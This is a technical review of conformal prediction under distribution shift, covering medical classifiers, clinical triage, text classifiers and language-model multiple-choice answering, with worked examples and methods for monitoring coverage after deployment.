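*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* (Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues, 2022) is an early application to prostate pathology. Mehrtens and colleagues criticize this study and others for relying on single-label sets to raise accuracy. Such sets are usually right more often than the rest, but the marginal guarantee does not apply to them separately.

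Recalibrating on labelled images from the new site restored average coverage in the studies that used them. For Camelyon17, 1,000 images were enough. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs with Monte Carlo* also recalibrated on 1,000 images from an outside collection and tested on another 1,000. Coverage was 80.4%, 90.2% and 94.6% for targets of 80%, 90% and 95%. At the 95% target, 6.4% of the prediction sets contained two or more cell types, whereas none did on the original data.

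Zhou and colleagues also ran their Camelyon17 test with only 10% of the target images from a new hospital. Every method reached 90% coverage overall. Auditing again gave more even coverage than recalibration alone, and its prediction sets were about the same size.

### A few labelled images per class

A hospital with very few labelled images can use them to adapt the model or to calibrate the prediction sets. If it uses the same images for both, the threshold will be too low, as it is when calibration reuses training examples.

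In *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Silva-Rodríguez, Fillioux and colleagues (2025) tested model adaptation on nine datasets of tissue samples, retinas and chest X-rays, with 4 to 19 classes each. For each kind of image, they adapted a different model that matches images with text descriptions. Adaptation with 16 labelled images per class raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. But when they also used the same images to set the conformal threshold, coverage fell below the 90% and 95% targets.

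Their solution is a form of full conformal prediction, which treats the new image in the same way as the labelled ones:

1. Give the new image one of the possible labels provisionally.
2. Adapt the model on the labelled images and the new one together.
3. Compute all the scores with the adapted model, and keep the provisional label if the new image's score is at or below the threshold.
4. Repeat this for every other label.

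When the provisional label is correct, the model has fitted the new image just as it fitted the others, so the new score is equally likely to have any rank, as the coverage proof requires.

Repeating this for every new image requires a fast way to adapt the model. The model represents images and text descriptions as vectors, and a class gets a high probability if its vector is similar to the image's. The researchers compute the adapted vector of class c directly:

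w(c) = t(c) + sum of the vectors of the labelled images in class c,

where t(c) is the vector of the text description. On a skin dataset with 16 classes, processing an image took about 30 milliseconds, compared with at least 2.8 seconds for ordinary training. The sets were up to 27% smaller than those of the unadapted model, with average coverage close to the target.

Coverage still differed from the target on several datasets, even for the unadapted model. Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues note that the test images came from different patients and that the labelled sample had equal numbers of every class, unlike the test data. A hospital that collects 16 examples of each disease therefore creates a label shift, which it would need class weights to correct.

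### Chest X-ray collections

A search found no studies that calibrate prediction sets on one large chest X-ray collection and test them on another. The class frequencies suggest that such a test would be demanding. The table shows the share of images with each finding, as reported in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026).

| Finding | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR | NIH ChestX-ray14 | PadChest |
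|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 43% | 24% | 12% | 6% |
| Oedema | 27% | 13% | 2% | 1% |
| Pneumonia | 3% | 8% | 1% | 5% |
| No finding | 11% | 33% | 54% | 33% |

Suppose a model only detects effusion, and its prediction sets contain the correct label for 60% of images with an effusion and 94% of images without one. Marginal coverage would be 90% on the NIH collection and 79% on CheXpert, even if the images within each class looked the same in both collections. In practice the images would also differ, because the collections come from hospitals with different patients and equipment.

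*Auditing Medical Vision-Language Models on Chest Radiographs* (2026) holds out whole institutions in a test on three public collections. But the models in that study return only a final answer, without a score for each label, so a conformal threshold cannot be applied to their outputs.

### Coverage of deaths and survivors

The largest study of patient records shows almost no loss of average coverage between hospitals, but very low coverage for patients who died. In *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, You, Ou and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths in hospital from data recorded during the first day of intensive care. They used the databases eICU (106,488 patients in 82 hospitals) and MIMIC-IV (58,879 patients in six care units of one hospital). They split the sites in 28 ways, never using the same site for both calibration and testing within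 a split, and fitted three types of model for each split, or 84 models in total.

With XGBoost, a model that combines many decision trees, the eICU prediction sets had 89.5% coverage against a target of 90%. But they included "death" for only 16.1% of the patients who died. Fewer than 11% of all patients died, so these misses had little effect on overall coverage. If the death rate was 10%, coverage of survivors must have been about 98%.

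The sets used LAC scores and contained 0.95 labels on average. With two labels and a single LAC threshold q, a set includes "survival" if the predicted risk of death is at most q, and "death" if the risk is at least 1 − q. Most calibration patients are survivors, so their scores largely determine q and therefore the cut-off for "death".

You and colleagues showed how arbitrary the second cut-off can be. They multiplied every patient's predicted odds of death by 4 and recalibrated. This did not change the patients' ranking, and overall coverage stayed at about 90%, but coverage of deaths rose from 16% to 59%. Dividing the odds by 4 instead lowered coverage of deaths to 2%.

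For example, suppose q is 0.40, so the prediction set includes "survival" when the predicted risk of death is at most 40% and "death" when it is at least 60%. Multiplying the odds of death by 4 raises a risk of 33% to 67%. If the new threshold is 0.67, the set still includes "survival" for original risks up to 33%, but it now includes "death" for original risks of 11% or more.

The researchers also calibrated separately by outcome and predicted risk. This raised coverage of deaths to about 91% in both databases, but 64% of eICU patients and 61% of MIMIC-IV patients then received both labels. The model did not separate the two outcomes well enough to cover both groups and still give most patients a single label.

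The paper's main method deals with another difference between hospitals, namely which measurements they record. It finds the measurement whose availability varies most between sites and computes separate thresholds for patients with and without it. Across the six combinations of database and model, the larger of the two groups' deviations from 90% coverage shrank by a median of 1.9 percentage points. When the researchers evaluated each eICU hospital separately, the improvement was less than half a percentage point for two of the models, and XGBoost did slightly worse, possibly by chance. Pooled results can look better because a hospital with 85% coverage and one with 95% average out to 90%.

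### Confident errors in kidney disease prediction

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) reports the most severe loss of coverage in these studies. Eniolade trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease in a public dataset of 400 patients from a hospital in India, 62.5% of whom had the disease. He calibrated LAC sets for 90% coverage on 60 of these patients, then tested them on another 61 and on 97 patients from Boston. The Boston patients came from a small demonstration version of MIMIC-IV, and 23 of them (24%) had the disease.

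| Model | Coverage, India | Average set size, India | Coverage, Boston | Empty sets, Boston | Single-label sets that were right, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 80.3% | 1.07 | 23.7% | 0% | 24% |
| Random forest | 96.7% | 0.97 | 20.6% | 20% | 26% |
| XGBoost | 96.7% | 0.97 | 22.7% | 53% | 48% |
| Support vector machine | 91.8% | 0.92 | 21.6% | 6% | 23% |
| Naive Bayes | 98.4% | 1.00 | 24.7% | 1% | 25% |

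No Boston prediction set contained both labels, so only single-label sets could contribute to coverage. The last two columns follow from this. For every model except XGBoost, about three quarters of the single-label sets were wrong.

The models' near-perfect performance in India contributed to this result. It gave the true labels scores close to 0, so the threshold was probably very low. If the threshold were 0.05, a label would need a probability of at least 95% to enter the set. Two labels cannot both reach 95%, so every set would contain one label or none, and a confidently wrong model would produce a single wrong label. *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* (2024) lists as a common misconception the belief that the conformal score itself protects against a shift.

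The models apparently labelled almost everyone in Boston as sick. Logistic regression's coverage was 23.7%, exactly the share of patients with the disease. XGBoost was less confident, so more than half of its prediction sets were empty, which was at least a sign that something was wrong.

Eniolade names the lower disease rate as the most direct cause of the models' inaccurate probabilities, but the lower rate cannot explain the fall in coverage. The random forest's sets missed two of the 61 test patients in India. Even if both were among the 23 healthy patients, the new disease rate alone would have lowered coverage only to 93%, so the data within each class must also have changed. The Boston data lacked seven of the 24 inputs, which Eniolade filled in with typical values from India.

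Another result suggests a problem with the data. In Boston, the models were hardly better than chance at assigning higher risk to sick patients than to healthy ones. This is surprising because the inputs included creatinine, a blood marker, and Eniolade used a formula based on it to decide which Boston patients had the disease. The inputs may not have meant the same thing in both datasets. He presents the Boston data as a stress test, and the results are not an estimate of how such models perform in hospitals.

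A study of pancreatic cancer lost less coverage but had the same kind of uninformative sets. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification of Pancreatic Ductal* tested a classifier for two tumour subtypes on another group of patients. Coverage was between 78% and 85% with a target of 95%, and the sets averaged 0.88 to 0.99 labels. Coverage was 84.7% both with and without importance weights for a covariate shift.

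The method with the highest coverage, 85.3%, returned exactly one label for every patient, so its coverage equaled its accuracy. Only sets containing both subtypes could have raised coverage further. The original threshold was too strict to admit a second label, and the weights did not relax it enough.

### Correcting for a new disease rate

Disease rates can differ widely even within one research programme. *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reports that 50.6% of the analysed participants with mild cognitive impairment in the first phase of ADNI, a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease, developed the disease, compared with 17.8% in later phases. A hospital that corrects a model's predictions for such a change and then calibrates as usual does not necessarily protect the sick patients.

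In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this procedure on patients with lung cancer. Two models trained on another group of patients predicted death within two years, one from clinical data and the other from measurements from scans. The triage rule releases a patient without review if the prediction set contains only "survival". It assigns an urgent review if the set contains only "death", and an ordinary review if the set contains both labels or neither.

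The target group had 123 patients, 28 of whom died. The researchers split it at random 200 times into 31 patients for the correction, 31 for calibration and 61 for testing. The correction multiplies every patient's predicted odds of death by the same factor, chosen so that the average prediction matches the observed death rate. The table gives the results for a coverage target of 90%.

| Method | Clinical model: patients reviewed | Clinical model: deaths released | Scan model: patients reviewed | Scan model: deaths released |
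|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold, no correction | 100% | 0% | 48% | 41% |
| One threshold, corrected odds | 43% | 39% | 48% | 41% |
| Class weights for label shift | 100% | 0% | 8% | 85% |
| A threshold for each outcome | 96% | 2% | 98% | 2% |

The correction more than halved the number of reviews for the clinical model, and marginal coverage hardly changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the triage rule then released 39% of the patients who went on to die. Among all released patients, 15% died, compared with 23% of the whole group.

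The correction had moved the errors from survivors to patients who died. Before it, the sets covered every death and about 89% of survivors. Afterwards they covered 61% of deaths and nearly all survivors. You and colleagues produced this effect deliberately by rescaling the odds.

The marginal guarantee allows this. If a share π of patients die, marginal coverage of at least 1 − α guarantees only that coverage of deaths is at least

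1 − α/π.

With α = 0.1 and π = 0.228, the formula gives 56%. It gives zero if 10% of patients or fewer die, as it does for the clinic that always answers "healthy".

With a separate threshold for each outcome, the rule released few of the patients who died, but mainly because it sent almost everyone to review. Setting the threshold for "death" requires at least nine deaths in the calibration sample, and samples of 31 patients contained 7.1 on average. In 77% of the splits, the sample had fewer than nine deaths, so every prediction set included "death" and the rule could not release anyone. With 61 calibration patients, this happened in only 1% of the splits, but the rule still sent 85% of patients to review and released 7% of those who died.

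The researchers calculate that a hospital with the same death rate needs 55 calibration patients to have at least a 90% chance that nine or more of them died. For an outcome that affects 1% of patients, the same calculation gives about 1,300.

These percentages are imprecise because every split reused the same 123 patients and a test sample contained only about 14 deaths. For the corrected clinical model, the share of deaths released had a standard deviation of 22 percentage points across splits. The researchers also excluded patients whose two-year outcome was unknown. The study still shows that stable coverage and fewer reviews are not evidence of safe releases.

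### Rare diagnoses

When there are hundreds of possible diagnoses, many have fewer than the nine cases needed for a separate threshold. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for Infrequent Classes*, Papaioannou, Jäger and colleagues (2026) group these rare diagnoses with medically related ones, using the hierarchies of two standard disease classifications, ICD-10 and CCSR. A common diagnosis keeps its own threshold, and a rare one shares a threshold with its group.

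They predicted patients' diagnoses in three clinical datasets, at least one with more than 1,000 classes, and report consistently better coverage of rare diagnoses. Unlike clustered conformal prediction, this method can assign a diagnosis to a group even when the diagnosis has too few cases to estimate its score distribution.

When a rare diagnosis is grouped with related ones, the coverage guarantee applies only to the group as a whole. If a common lung infection makes up most of the group, the prediction sets could still miss every case of a rare one. Grouping works best when the related diagnoses are about equally difficult for the classifier. The group's guarantee can also fail when the classifier is used at a new hospital.

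### Large sets with two labels

When there are only two labels, a prediction set containing both shows only that the model is uncertain. Mehrtens and colleagues describe two systems with 90% coverage. One gives 80% of patients a correct single label, 10% both labels and 10% a wrong single label. The other gives 90% of patients both labels and 10% a wrong single label, so every single label it gives is wrong.

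If no set is empty, all the misses are single-label sets, so the share of these that are wrong is

miss rate / (1 − share of sets with both labels).

In the eICU experiment with separate calibration by outcome and risk, 64% of patients received both labels. Sets with both labels always contain the true outcome, so if 10% of all sets missed it, the misses were all among the other 36%, and about 28% of those sets were wrong. At the same coverage, single labels can therefore be less reliable when more patients receive both labels.

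More classes do not help if they lead to the same few decisions. Mehrtens and colleagues also used HAM10K, a dataset of seven skin conditions, on which their networks were 78% accurate. When they grouped the conditions as benign or malignant, most of the sets at high coverage targets included both kinds. A list of three conditions is useful if all three are benign, but much less so if one is melanoma. The sets also covered melanoma less often than the target, and ordinary moles, the most common class, more often.

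Coverage also doesn't penalize prediction sets for including labels that no expert would consider. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* tested three conformal methods on three models and compared their prediction sets with the sets of labels that several experts had given to the same images. The paper concludes that coverage alone therefore overestimates the methods' performance.

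### Findings that can occur together

A chest X-ray model may look for 14 findings, several of which can be present at once. In an ordinary prediction set, "effusion, oedema, pneumonia" means that one of the three is probably correct, but a doctor might read the list as three findings in the same patient. Treating each combination of findings as a separate label would require 2¹⁴, or 16,384, labels, which is far too many.

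The usual solution is to treat each finding as a separate yes-or-no question. *Risk-Sensitive Conformal Prediction for Catheter Placement Detection in Chest X-rays* (2025) does this for 11 conditions, each with its own threshold, and targets 90% coverage. For a model with 14 findings, the output would be 14 sets, each containing "present", "absent", both or neither. A doctor could then see, for example, that an effusion is likely and that only the pneumonia is uncertain.

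With 90% coverage for each of the 14 findings, the whole report can be right for fewer than 90% of patients. If errors on the findings were independent, all 14 sets would contain the right answer for only 0.9¹⁴, or 23%, of patients. Dividing the 10% miss rate by 14, to about 0.7% for each finding, guarantees 90% coverage for the whole report without assuming independence. Each threshold then needs at least 139 calibration images before it can exclude anything, and the sets would contain both "present" and "absent" much more often.

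Many of the 14 questions also share the weakness of the mortality predictions, because findings such as pneumothorax appear in only about 5% of the NIH images. Separate thresholds for "present" and "absent" would need at least nine positive images for each finding, but VinDr-CXR, a collection of about 18,000 chest X-rays, has only one image with oedema.

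## Text classifiers and language models

Many text classifiers choose among only a few labels. A toxicity filter may have two, and the AG News dataset has four. With so few labels, an average set size near 1 can hide serious failures. Suppose a filter returns one label for 80% of comments, both labels for 10% and neither for 10%. The average is one label per comment, the same as for a flawless filter. But if a quarter of the single labels are wrong, coverage is only 70%, made up of the 60% of comments with a correct single label and the 10% with both labels. Evaluations should report the average together with the share of empty sets and the accuracy of single-label sets.

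Text can shift in topic, source, period or author, and these changes often affect the labels as well as the words. A moderation team may tighten its rules, so a comment it once allowed now counts as toxic. A word that is an insult from one group of authors may be friendly from another. Importance weights for the inputs cannot correct either change. A bank's customers may start asking about a product that did not exist when the bank calibrated its classifier, which creates a class with no calibration examples.

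A language model may have seen a benchmark's questions and answers during pre-training, which lowers the scores of their true labels. Randomly splitting that benchmark into calibration and test questions does not reveal the problem, because both sets are equally familiar to the model and measured coverage stays at 90%. Users' new questions will tend to have higher scores, so coverage falls, just as it does when calibration reuses training examples.

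### Text classifiers in a new domain

The most direct experiment would calibrate a classifier on text from one source and test it on text from another. A short search found no such studies from 2025 and 2026 on news topics, reviews, toxicity or intent detection (working out what a customer wants), though some may exist.

For ordinary text classifiers, the evidence for correcting a shift comes mainly from tests on AG News with simulated label shift and from similar tests by Li and colleagues on N24News. These tests support using class weights with error intervals when only the mix of topics changes. They did not measure how well a threshold set on one newspaper's articles works on another newspaper, on social media or on articles written five years later.

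Such a test is hard to build because two collections seldom define their labels in the same way. One newspaper may file a story under "business" that another would file under "technology". A loss of coverage could then come from differences in the labelling rules, the writing or both. Having the same annotators label a sample from each source would help to separate the two causes.

### From answer options to prediction sets

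There is more evidence on language models that answer multiple-choice questions, because the options work like class labels. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, used this procedure:

1. Give the model the question and its options, and end the prompt where the letter of the answer should come next.
2. Read the model's logits, its raw outputs before the softmax, for the letters A, B, C and D.
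3. Apply the softmax to these four numbers alone.
4. Use one minus an option's probability as its LAC score, and calibrate as usual.

For example, logits of 4, 3, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01. With a threshold of 0.78, the prediction set contains A and B.

Kumar and colleagues tested LLaMA-13B, an early open model, on 16 subjects from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. They averaged the probabilities over ten prompts, each with a different worked example, to reduce the effect of wording. When calibration and test questions came from the same subject, coverage was close to or slightly above the 90% target. Average set size ranged from 2.4 of the four options for marketing to 3.7 for formal logic. Random scores would reach the target with an average set size of 3.6, so the sets for formal logic were practically useless.

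*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (Mariya, 2026) found the same weakness in two newer but still small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Jais-adapted-7B. Mariya calibrated and tested within each of two medical benchmarks, so there was no shift. The table shows the results for a 90% target, after she rescaled the probabilities to reduce overconfidence.

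| Model and language | Accuracy | Coverage | Average set size | Share of the options | Sets with every option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, English | 56% | 90.5% | 2.51 | 63% | 25% |
| Qwen, Arabic | 43% | 90.1% | 3.26 | 78% | 40% |
| Jais, English | 37% | 90.2% | 3.44 | 86% | 55% |
| Jais, Arabic | 31% | 90.0% | 3.68 | 89% | 67% |

The two benchmarks cover different subjects and levels, so the differences between languages may have causes other than language. Confident mistakes help explain the large prediction sets. Before rescaling, Qwen gave one option more than 99% probability on 69% of the English questions, and a third of those answers were wrong. The correct option therefore had a probability below 1% on about 24% of all the English questions. A threshold that covers 90% of the correct answers has to admit many options with probabilities that low.

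The scores also depend on which symbols count as an answer. Jais often answered Arabic questions with an Arabic letter instead of a Latin one. Counting only Latin letters changed its highest-scoring option on 35% of the Arabic questions but barely affected accuracy. A different prompt format can therefore change the scores even when the questions stay the same.

### Calibrating on one subject and testing on another

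Kumar and colleagues also calibrated on one MMLU subject and tested on another. With a threshold calibrated on high school computer science, the prediction sets contained the correct answer for only about 83% of business ethics questions. Coverage changed less between related subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge.

That one figure is weak evidence. If each subject had 100 questions, the minimum allowed, coverage would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about four percentage points, so a shortfall of seven points in one of 240 possible pairs would not be surprising.

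Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, using about 10,000 six-option MMLU questions divided into 17 subjects. They tested 16 open models on all 272 ordered pairs of subjects. For every model, coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and for several models it was below target on more than half of them. The paper shows coverage and set sizes only in plots. The models include Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, both from 2023, so the results may not apply to today's much stronger models. MMLU was also public before these models appeared. If their training data included more of the questions in some subjects than in others, part of the apparent subject shift could be a difference in memorization.

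Lin and colleagues propose a correction, DS-CP, that needs a batch of unlabelled target questions. A separate model turns each question into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. DS-CP then uses a classifier to estimate importance weights from these numbers, as Tibshirani and colleagues did.

With so many numbers, a new question can outweigh the whole calibration set, which makes the threshold infinite. DS-CP therefore replaces the new question's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set. Suppose five of 500 calibration questions have weight 20 and the rest have weight 1. The calibration weights add up to 595, and the replacement weight brings the total to 615. The threshold must cover 90% of 615, or 553.5, which is 93% of the calibration weight. The threshold thus has to cover more than 90% of the calibration weight, with a larger margin when a few questions dominate. An effective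 sample size of at least 81 guarantees a finite threshold at the 90% target.

DS-CP raised median coverage for all 16 models, and Lin and colleagues call the accompanying increase in set size modest. Their theorem extends the bound of Barber and colleagues to weights estimated from the questions, but users still need target labels to compute the bound.

The researchers argue that DS-CP adapts to the shift rather than just enlarging every set, because coverage rose most on the pairs where ordinary sets did worst. But enlarging every set can produce the same pattern. If the larger sets captured half of the missing answers, coverage would rise from 70% to 85% on one pair but only from 90% to 95% on another. Comparing DS-CP with ordinary sets of the same average size would show how much the weights contribute.

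Another approach is to decline questions that look unlike the calibration data. *SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures a model's uncertainty about a new question by how widely the model spreads its probability over possible answers. It then computes the share of all questions, the calibration questions plus the new one, on which the model is at least this uncertain. If only two of 99 calibration questions meet this condition, the share is 3/100, and a system with a 5% cut-off declines to answer.

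They tested on MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark on which most questions have ten options. They sampled answers from the model repeatedly, and a prediction set could contain only options that appeared in the samples. This sets a minimum miss rate, because no threshold can add an answer the model never produced. With Llama 3.1 8B, they set the permitted miss rate at 28%, the highest such minimum of any discipline. Without filtering, miss rates still went far above this limit when calibration and test questions came from different disciplines. Filtering can remove questions on which the model is unusually uncertain, but it can't catch confident mistakes because they look like easy questions.

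Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) change the conformal score in *Beyond Surface Statistics*. At each layer of the network, they measure how much seeing the question raises the probability of a sampled answer. They add up these changes and combine the total with how often the model gave that answer.

Across five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, tested on pairs of MMLU-Pro disciplines, this score had an average miss rate of 11.9%, compared with 14.4% for the stronger version of SConU. Its average set was also smaller, with 1.80 options instead of 2.17. Since both improved, the new score must rank the options better. The summary of these results does not give a target miss rate, so it supports the comparison between methods but does not show that either one met its target. The method also needs access to the model's internal layers, which providers of closed models do not usually allow.

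### Adjusting the threshold to the mix of domains

Sometimes the target contains the same domains as the source but in different proportions. This is like label shift with domains in place of classes, since the distribution of data within each domain stays the same. In *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) estimate the new proportions and adjust the threshold accordingly.

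First, a domain classifier estimates the probability λ(k) that a new input comes from domain k. If the calibration set has n(k) examples from that domain, and m(k, q) of them score at or below q, the threshold is the smallest q for which

Σₖ λ(k) · m(k, q) / (n(k) + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

Suppose a sentiment classifier has 99 calibration examples from product reviews and 99 from forum posts, which are harder to classify. The last three columns show the left-hand side of the formula for different mixes of the two.

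| Threshold q | Reviews at or below q | Posts at or below q | Half reviews, half posts | 20% reviews, 80% posts | 90% reviews, 10% posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 92 | 72 | 82% | 76% | 90% |
| 0.80 | 97 | 83 | 90% | 86% | 96% |
| 0.85 | 98 | 88 | 93% | 90% | 97% |

The threshold for 90% coverage is 0.80 for an even mix of forum text and reviews, 0.85 when most of the text comes from the forum, and 0.70 when most of it is reviews.

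The paper develops three versions. The first computes a threshold for each input from the domain classifier's output. The second averages the outputs over a batch of inputs and uses a single threshold. The third needs no domain labels. It keeps the calibration examples most similar to the new input and computes a threshold from them, giving the closest ones the most weight.

The first two versions have coverage theorems, but the conditions are stricter than they seem. For the batch version, the domain classifier's average output must equal the true domain proportions in every possible mix. In a mix made up entirely of forum posts, the average probability of "forum" must be 100%, so the classifier must be certain about every post. Coverage is therefore guaranteed for every mix only if the classifier can always tell the domains apart. The version without domain labels has no coverage theorem.

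Wang, Bakman and colleagues tested the methods on ImageNet, using 26 groups of three related classes as domains. They drew 100 random mixes of these domains, most dominated by a few. The table gives average coverage for a 90% target, with the standard deviation across mixes in percentage points.

| Network and score | Ordinary threshold | Threshold for each image | Threshold for each batch | True mix known |
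|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, LAC | 90.5% ± 2.6 | 91.0% ± 0.9 | 91.2% ± 0.6 | 91.2% ± 0.6 |
| ViT, APS | 90.4% ± 2.1 | 90.9% ± 0.6 | 91.2% ± 0.5 | 91.2% ± 0.5 |
| ResNet-50, LAC | 90.7% ± 2.7 | 90.9% ± 0.9 | 91.2% ± 0.8 | 91.1% ± 0.8 |
| CLIP, LAC | 90.9% ± 2.3 | 91.0% ± 0.7 | 91.2% ± 0.7 | 91.2% ± 0.7 |

Ordinary sets met the target on average, but a mix two standard deviations below the average had only about 85% coverage. Both methods reduced the variation by roughly two thirds or more. The extra point of coverage comes from the "+1" in the formula, which applies to each domain separately. With about 75 calibration images per domain, the threshold has to cover 0.9 × 76/75, or 91.2%, of the weighted calibration images. In a test with 15 domains and about 425 calibration images per domain, average coverage was much closer to 90%.

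The version without domain labels also varied less than ordinary sets, though more than the other two. Its results depend on a setting that controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. In further experiments, the researchers tuned this setting separately for each network, score and target, with values from 0.2 to about 2. They do not describe a separate dataset for the tuning, so a user without target labels might not get equally good results. They report no set sizes for any version.

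In the language experiment, the task is to detect when a model's short answer is false, so the output is a warning or no warning instead of a set of labels. Llama 3 8B answered trivia questions from TriviaQA and school mathematics problems from GSM8K, and GPT-4o judged which answers were wrong. Wang, Bakman and colleagues calibrated only on the wrong answers, choosing a threshold that would flag a desired share of them. This share, called recall, replaces coverage. They used the version of their method without domain labels and varied the proportions of trivia and mathematics in the test data.

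Average recall was roughly on target with either an ordinary or an adjusted threshold. For all three uncertainty scores tested, recall varied less from one mix to another with the adjusted threshold. But the paper does not report how many correct answers the system also flagged, and a system that flags everything has 100% recall.

Trivia questions and mathematics problems are also unusually easy to tell apart. Reviews from two shops, or articles from two newspapers, may look so similar that the closest calibration examples to a test example come from both sources, even if the classifier makes more mistakes on one source.

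## Monitoring coverage in use, and whether the sets help people

Every correction for a shift relies on assumptions or new labels, so hospitals and companies have to keep checking their prediction sets after they start using them. They can detect some warning signs from the inputs and the sets alone, but they need true labels to measure coverage.

### What users can check without labels

A user can compare new inputs with the calibration inputs and track the average set size and the shares of sets with no label, one label or every label. If half the sets suddenly contain every diagnosis, something has changed. But these figures don't measure coverage. The average set can shrink while coverage falls, as happened on the low-contrast ImageNet photographs, and an increase in single-label sets can mean that patients are easier to diagnose or that the classifier is making more confident mistakes.

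Inputs can also change without reducing coverage. In a comment on *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, an analyst of health insurance claims reports good coverage over long periods, even through the Covid pandemic, although drift measures suggested that "everything drifts all the time". The analyst, who mostly predicts costs, wonders whether a fall in coverage would be a better measure of drift.

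### A check with 200 labelled cases

Suppose a clinic aims for 90% coverage and obtains the true diagnoses of 200 randomly chosen patients. If coverage really is 90%, the number of patients whose prediction set contains the true diagnosis follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 180 and a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.9 × 0.1), or about 4.2. That number lies between 171 and 188 in about 97% of such samples, so observed coverage from 85.5% to 94% is compatible with the target.

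If the threshold comes from 500 calibration examples, chance variation in that set widens the range to roughly 85% to 95%.

A sample of 200 reliably detects only large drops in coverage. The count falls below 171 about 97% of the time if coverage has dropped to 80%, but only about half the time if it has dropped to 85%.

The patients must also be a random sample of everyone who received a prediction set. If the clinic biopsies only patients whose set includes "cancer", it will find almost none of the cancers that the sets missed, and coverage will look better than it is.

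Ruling out rare and dangerous errors takes far more data. Even with no errors in the sample, a clinic needs 59 severe cases to show with 95% confidence that the error rate on such cases is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) proposes a procedure that certifies such a limit only when the labelled cases support it. In tests on three kinds of medical images, the procedure certified the 5% limit for two and the 1% limit for none, because there were too few severe cases to certify 1% even if the system had made no errors.

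### Tests that can be read after every case

The range of 171 to 188 is valid for a single check. A clinic that repeats the check on 20 separate batches has about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm, even if coverage stays at 90% throughout. Sequential tests allow a user to look after every case without this problem. They work like a series of bets against the claim that the sets miss no more than 10% of the labels:

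1. Start with a capital of 1.
2. After each labelled case, multiply the capital by 2 if the set missed the true label and by 8/9 if it contained it.
3. Raise the alarm if the capital reaches 20.

The bet is fair at a miss rate of 10%, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. Ville's inequality (1939) states that capital starting at 1 in a fair game has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. The chance of a false alarm over the life of the system is therefore at most 5%, however often the clinic checks.

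If coverage falls to 50% at the start, the alarm comes after about 12 labelled cases on average. Detecting a fall to 80% takes about 75 cases, and detecting a fall to 85% takes more than 800. With smaller bets, the alarm for a fall to 85% would come sooner.

A long period of good coverage makes the test slower to detect a later fall, because the capital shrinks. After 200 patients at 90% coverage, the capital is typically below 0.001, and the test then takes about 240 cases to detect a fall to 80%. The clinic can avoid this by resetting the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1. False alarms then become inevitable in the long run, so the alarm level has to be much higher than 20 to keep them rare.

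With conformal martingales, introduced by Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman in 2003, the user bets on p-values instead of hits and misses. The p-value for each new labelled case is the share of all true-label scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as high as the new score, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. One fair bet multiplies the capital by 1/(2√p), so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5 and a p-value of 0.81 reduces it to 56% of its previous value.

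This test also uses how badly each true label fits, so it can react to rising scores before the sets miss many labels. However, it tests exchangeability rather than coverage, so an alarm does not prove that coverage is below the target. A user can run the same test without labels on a quantity such as the classifier's entropy, but it then detects only changes in the inputs.

### One shift with eight different outcomes

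*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) illustrates the difference between detecting a shift and detecting a loss of coverage. Lee trained LightGBM classifiers to predict eight fields in supply-chain records, such as the payment terms of an order. LightGBM builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The training data came from before February 2020. Lee used half of the records from February to July 2020 for calibration, the other half for a first test, and later records for a second test.

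The table gives average coverage over 50 training runs, with APS scores and a target of 90%. The last column is explained below.

| Field | Classes | Coverage, February–July 2020 | Coverage, after July 2020 | Share of the top input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 91% | 14% | 54% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 94% | 22% | 51% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91% | 73% | 49% |
| Sales group | 459 | 84% | 12% | 47% |
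| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 43% |
| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 95% | 84% | 29% |
| Plant | 35 | 92% | 81% | 24% |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 96% | 87% | 24% |

Three standard shift detectors flagged all eight tasks, including the sales office, where coverage did not change. The strength of their signals barely correlated with the loss of coverage (rank correlation at most 0.19). One detector, the population stability index, flagged every task partly because Lee counted any value above 0.002 as a shift, while the usual cut-off is 0.1.

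Another detector trains a classifier to distinguish old records from new ones, and the classifier was right more than 99.9% of the time. This is easy when the records contain document numbers, since hardly any number occurs in both periods. But new numbers alone probably don't explain the collapse in coverage, because when Lee repeated the experiment on records from 2018 and 2019, the three worst tasks lost no more than two percentage points.

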